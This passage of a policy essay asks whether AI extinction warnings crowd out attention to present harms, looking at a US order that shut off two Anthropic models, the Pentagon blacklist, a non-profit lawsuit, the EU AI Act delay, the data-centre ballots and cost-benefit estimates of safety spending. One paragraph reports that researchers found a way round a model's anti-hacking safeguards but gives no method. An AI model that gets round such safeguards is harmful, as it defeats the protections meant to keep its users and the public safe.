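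Amodei has a different explanation for his company's commercial success. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, safety research pays because it makes a better product, even for customers who don't believe that AI could kill everyone.

### The order that took two models offline

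On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company not to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

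Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, was an American company telling officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but his letter gave no such exemption for Fable 5.

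Anthropic's warnings probably contributed to this order, but they were not its main cause. The company's statements about Mythos in April had given officials reason to take a broken safeguard seriously. Two days before the order, Anthropic had also asked that the government be given the power to block unsafe models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But it wanted a fair legal process, and it objected that it had received only verbal evidence.

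Officials might well have acted without the warnings. On 26 June, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. This suggests officials were worried about what the newest models could do, whoever made them. Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may also have counted against it. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, welcomed the order, saying that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation".

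### The Pentagon's blacklist

Those bad relations began with a dispute earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for foreign threats. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

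Anthropic sued twice over being designated a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

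Anthropic gave up government business in a dispute over what soldiers and officials could do with its existing models, not because of its extinction warnings. A company that had never mentioned extinction could have refused the same uses. The dispute was partly about surveillance, which is a present harm.

### A lawsuit built on quotations

On 12 November, a week before trading began, four non-profits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs included the consumer group Public Citizen and the online-safety group Heat Initiative. They relied on a California law against unfair business practices and asked the court to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best existing model.

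In this case the warnings contributed to the cost, because the plaintiffs used them as evidence. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the complaint cites comments by Amodei and Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

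In a filing two days earlier for its share sale, Anthropic had written that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Athrappully (2026) notes in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs also cite this passage in their complaint. The disclosure protects Anthropic from its shareholders, but it was also useful to people who wanted to stop the company's research.

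The plaintiffs had other grounds too, including the break-in at Hugging Face. They also sued Meta, though none of its leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so keeping quiet did not protect it from being sued. OpenAI already faced lawsuits from Florida and eight other states, mostly over harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but the break-in had also given it a reason to pause.

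## Rules on present harms in 2026: Europe's delay and America's data-centre votes

On 27 July 2026, the European Union gave makers of hiring software another 16 months to meet new rules on bias, which had been due to apply six days later. On 3 November, American voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Warnings about catastrophe were prominent that year, yet the European delay weakened protection against present harms while the American votes strengthened it, so distraction by talk of extinction can't fully explain both decisions.

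### What Europe postponed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, the pricing of life and health insurance, education, policing, migration and the courts among the uses covered. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds software for monitoring, promoting and dismissing staff. Makers of these systems must address bias, inaccuracy, unpredictable behaviour, weak security and a lack of transparency. The duties protect job applicants, employees, borrowers, pupils and migrants, who rarely choose the software that assesses them and may not know it exists.

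The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set these dates:

| Rule | Old starting date | New starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
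| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Ban on nudification apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will affect some people long after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, though a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. If a company starts selling a program in October 2027 that ranks job applicants, it could still sell the same version in 2030 without meeting the duties. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale.

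Developers of general-purpose models got no extra time. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with heavier duties for the most capable models. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine them. Some rules on present harms also stayed in force, including bans on social scoring and on software meant to read the emotions of workers or pupils.

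The main new protection is the ban on nudification apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems built for these purposes, and to other image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the maker lacks adequate safeguards. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the Commission had not proposed the ban and that the European Parliament asked for it during the final negotiations.

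European legislators were still willing to act against an abuse with obvious victims, but they postponed duties that would have helped people who seldom learn why a program rejected them. They also kept the rules for the most capable models on schedule while delaying the rules for everyday uses. Critics of existential-risk framing complain about this order of priorities.

### AlgorithmWatch and the tobacco comparison

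AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making in Europe, had already accused the industry of using future risks to weaken rules on current ones. Its head of journalism, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), compared AI executives with the heads of American cigarette companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published in April 2026. The cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and chose to answer evidence that smoking was dangerous by calling for more research, a tactic that other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead advertise an enormous future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers can control their machines.

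He supports this by pointing to a change in official language. American and European documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

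The speech is good evidence that the warning had reached the top of the Commission, along with a remedy the companies liked. The evidence about motive is much weaker. Kayser-Bril has no equivalent of the Plaza Hotel meeting, and he concedes that the executives more likely noticed the power of the story than planned it together. He also thinks politicians and journalists probably found the story easier to relate to than statistical bias. That describes opportunism, a lesser charge than the strategy in his title. His example of Meta also shows that companies still use the tobacco method. In a court case in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

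The chronology is a bigger problem. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025, 26 months after von der Leyen's speech. In between, in June 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act, including the high-risk duties. If warnings of extinction had distracted European legislators from hiring software, those duties should have been in most danger in the year after the extinction statement. Mistral and its industry allies did weaken other parts of the Act in that period, but they did so by playing the danger down.

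### Unfinished standards and fear of falling behind

Officials attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the texts in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying, "This is not about backing down from the rules."

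The missed deadlines are documented, so this was more than an excuse, but it doesn't explain everything. The Commission let the rules for general-purpose models begin without requesting standards, and relied on a code of practice instead. Agreeing on a code is easier with a few large developers than with every maker of business software, though officials might have tried harder to publish interim guidance. Legislators also granted relief that had little to do with standards. They extended lighter paperwork and lower fines to companies with up to 749 employees, took most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope, and softened the duty to train staff.

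The desire to make European companies more competitive explains these changes better. Legislators said they wanted to promote competitiveness and innovation by helping companies that must follow both the AI Act and product-safety law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, found the same concern in the public debate and linked it to the call for a more competitive Europe by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that legislators postponed the requirements without fixing them. TRT World mentions reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules, and that Washington had also raised concerns.

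Belsunces Gonçalves treats fear of extinction and excitement about growth as parts of the same hype, but they lead to different policies. Ministers who think AI might kill everyone have a reason to restrain the most capable models, while those who think Europe is losing an economic race have a reason to relax the rules for all companies, including makers of lifts and payroll software. The Omnibus looks much more like a response to the economic worry. If so, the duties it postponed would have been no less likely to be postponed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

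The race with China has played a similar role in Washington. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out that the Trump administration relied on voluntary promises from companies both on the effect of data centres on household electricity bills and on the safety of advanced models. It avoided binding rules on both subjects, whereas an administration distracted by extinction would presumably have produced binding rules on that risk.

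### Forty of 41 ballots

American voters concerned about electricity bills favoured tighter rules on data centres in nearly every 2026 vote on the issue. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, with 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was Harwood in North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Trackers differ over what to include, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites counts of 45 and 46. For the whole of 2026, Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports Ballotpedia's tally of 46 results for tighter limits out of 47 decided.

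Many of the margins were wide. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of voters in Sunbury backed a ban on large facilities and 87 per cent in Perry backed restrictions. Many of the successful measures only capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or applied for a limited period, such as 180 days. Javaid's *From data centers to abortion* (2026) notes that some required public hearings. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the measures by describing them as bans on construction or halts to planned projects.

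Mother Jones also reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures. The distraction hypothesis is most plausible for people who set agendas, such as editors and committee chairs, but residents who could collect enough signatures did not need those people's attention. They won even though, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance, technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1.

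Exit polls suggest that data centres influenced votes for Congress as well. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of voters told NBC that data centres were crucial to their choice, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new one in their community. But Free Press Journal and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) both say NBC asked about "AI and data centers", so some of that 56 per cent may have been thinking about AI's effect on jobs, or even extinction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. In a Marquette poll in Wisconsin, they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

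A survey of 1,000 American adults in August gives a better idea of why people objected. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Another 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. A few months after the publicity about Mythos, people's main complaints were clearly about local and environmental harms.

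Warnings about advanced AI may have added to opposition to data centres. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were those who opposed local data centres. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Landes is right that a vote about noise and electricity bills is not a mandate to ban superintelligence, but evidently neither cause drew voters away from the other.

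In one small case, US senators gave more time to a present harm than to extinction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres and change how the federal government grants permits. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence was still in committee.

The local votes will probably have a modest practical effect. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans nationwide have so far delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. Limits on new construction could also let the owners of existing data centres charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. That would put them in the position of Yandle's bootleggers, although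 nothing suggests that they asked for the limits.

The votes are also better evidence about some present harms than others. Residents get an electricity bill every month, and everyone in a town can hear a noisy cooling fan. If a program marks down a woman's job application, she may never find out, and she has no neighbours with the same grievance. Protection against harms like hers depends much more on regulators and campaign groups, and Europe has postponed the rules that cover them.

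### How much is it worth spending on extinction?

Whether moving effort from present harms to preventing extinction would be a mistake depends on how large the risk of extinction is and how far effort can reduce it. Charles Jones (2025) tried to work this out with cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that would be $5,000 a year each. But spending the money makes sense only if it reduces the risk, so he built a model with these assumptions:

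- without any spending, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, at a single moment ten years from now;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the remaining life of an average American, ten years from now, is worth about 120 years of average consumption;
- future generations count for nothing.

He gives a rough formula for the share of GDP to spend each year:

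*share = (removable risk × value of life) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)*

With his numbers, the first part is 0.005 × 120, or 0.6, and the second is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4, or 40 per cent of GDP. Jones warns that the formula is unreliable for such large amounts, because each extra dollar spent removes less risk than the one before and is a greater sacrifice. The full model gives 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

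| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |
| Risk is 0.1 per cent | 0% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In about two-thirds it was at least 1 per cent, or roughly $290 billion a year for the United States.

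Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if its probability is as low as Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, believes. That figure is for removing the risk completely, which no one is offering to do.

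In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp call this kind of arithmetic "false precision". Anyone can measure the odds of a coin toss by tossing a coin many times, but the probability of extinction rests on experts' opinions about something that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp, like Bareis and colleagues, object that numbers make such opinions look objective. They also object that multiplying a small probability by countless future lives will outweigh any present concern, and that human rights do not fit into the calculation.

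Jones gives future lives no value in his main calculation, so the complaint about them does not apply to him, but the complaint about probabilities does. In his model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP if the risk is one in 100 and nothing if it is one in 1,000, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. The figure he chose is well below the 5 or 10 per cent that the median AI researcher gave in a large survey. There is even less evidence for his assumptions about effectiveness, because no one knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy. Still, a government has to decide how much to spend even if it refuses to name a probability. Spending almost nothing can be justified only by guessing that the risk is very small or that money can't reduce it.

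Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that governments will act on it. She looks at US spending on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, the country has spent about $3 billion to reduce the chance of a devastating strike over ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would use. The United States may spend so little partly because other countries benefit without paying. With AI, other countries could also speed up while America slowed down, which would be worse. Voters also find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough against a danger whose probability is a matter of opinion.

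Jones's result does not justify neglecting present harms, even if all his numbers are right. In his model, the money comes from people's general consumption, not from the budget for enforcing discrimination law. A country that gave up 1 per cent of its GDP for AI safety could still afford to inspect hiring software. The model leaves out the time of legislators and skilled regulators, which is harder to expand. Moving some of that time from present harms to AI safety might be worthwhile if the risk is as high as 1 per cent and their work would reduce it. Europe's delay made no such trade. It saved companies the cost of complying with the high-risk duties, and legislators did not ask them to spend any of the savings on preventing a catastrophe.
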